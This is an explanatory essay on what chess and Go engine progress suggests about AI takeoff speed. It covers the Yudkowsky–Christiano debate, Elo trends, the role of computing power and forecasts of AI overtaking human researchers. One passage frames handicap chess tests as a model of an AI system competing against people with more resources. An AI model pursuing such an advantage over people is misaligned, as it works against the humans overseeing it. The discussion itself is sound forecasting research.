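Soon after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, gjm estimated in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish's. At 20 points per doubling, the same power might have gained Stockfish 240 points, more than AlphaZero's lead. The comment concluded that the result was "just about" consistent with the best neural network for chess having a size of zero, meaning that an engine would do best without one. NNUE ruled out that possibility less than three years later by making Stockfish stronger on an ordinary processor. The hardware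 objection was reasonable, but one rating gap could not show that neural evaluation had no future in chess.

Games also leave out Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting sudden change, that AI may improve AI. Stockfish does not write its own next version, and AlphaZero's training improved its play without improving the program that trained it. Christiano agreed that events would move extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI rose as AlphaZero's play did. But he expected AI to speed up human researchers a little at first, then more, over a period of years, and the board-game record can't settle that disagreement.

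### Ratings and practical effects

A steady rise in rating can produce an abrupt change in who wins. Brundage puts Lee Sedol near 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, about 1,600 points above Crazy Stone. At 200 points a year, programs starting from the 2012 level would have reached him around 2020. They would have posed little threat to professionals for most of that time, and then the world's best players would have started losing within a year or two. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about four years before that date, which put the victory less far ahead of the trend than AlphaGo Zero's rating.

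AlphaZero's win over Stockfish drew worldwide attention, but chess engines had already been far stronger than human players for years, so the win changed little about whether humans could beat engines.

The same problem later came up with language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute over a standard test of how well a model predicts text, on which OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the earlier trend. Gwern objected that nobody could have known from the scores when a model would become useful, because a small improvement on the test might be the difference between a toy and a valuable tool. Yudkowsky added that smooth measures are little help if nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability.

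Christiano answered that he was also willing to forecast practical measures, such as what people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and that he expected those to rise gradually too. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he rejected these. The blog's author largely agreed with Christiano, but accepted that AlphaGo had been a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go engines.

A program's economic value may not rise in step with its Elo rating. A chess engine that gains 50 points is stronger than its predecessor, but it may be worth no more to a customer who already lost every game to the old version. A program that becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised for the first time may be worth far more, even if its test score rose just as little. A forecaster who uses a rating trend to predict economic effects therefore needs a separate estimate of what each further improvement is worth.

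### Later arguments about the pace of AI

In November 2021 Yudkowsky also cited EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that learns Atari video games from far less play. He thought the reported results, if correct, contradicted Christiano's view at the frontier of research, in an area where DeepMind had already invested heavily. This was a better test of Christiano's explanation than Go, because neglect could not easily account for a jump there. But the improvement was in how much experience a program needs, so it can't be compared with a gap in Elo.

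Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's estimate, but only weakly, because it is one result and the two forecasts were not far apart.

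In *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), economists study how much computing power has improved performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, and performance rose linearly only because computing power grew exponentially. *performance trends in ai* had drawn a similar conclusion from AlphaGo's hardware tests, and argued that faster progress would require better algorithms.

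This relationship can support either side. If computing power stops growing exponentially, progress should slow. If a company suddenly multiplies its spending by 100, a field can make years of progress at once, as Go did. Progress can then slow when nobody can afford another such increase.

Readers have also used chess to separate the effects of better software from those of faster hardware. One reader of *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* returned to it several times when estimating how fast algorithms improve and how fast an AI takeoff might be. The same reader asked for tests in which the stronger engine starts with fewer pieces. These would show how much of a material disadvantage better play can overcome, which may be more relevant to an AI system competing with people who have more resources.

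Some forecasters now apply the chess record to AI research itself. Chess engines gained about 400 points a decade from the 1960s to the 2020s, while hardware became hundreds of times faster each decade. These forecasters argue that if skill at AI research followed the same pattern, AI would overtake human researchers gradually, though faster than in chess because spending on AI is growing faster. But nobody has rated researchers and AI systems on one scale, as chess engines were rated from thousands of games. Converting a rating gap into years of progress requires dividing it by an earlier yearly gain on the same scale, and no such gain has been measured for AI research.
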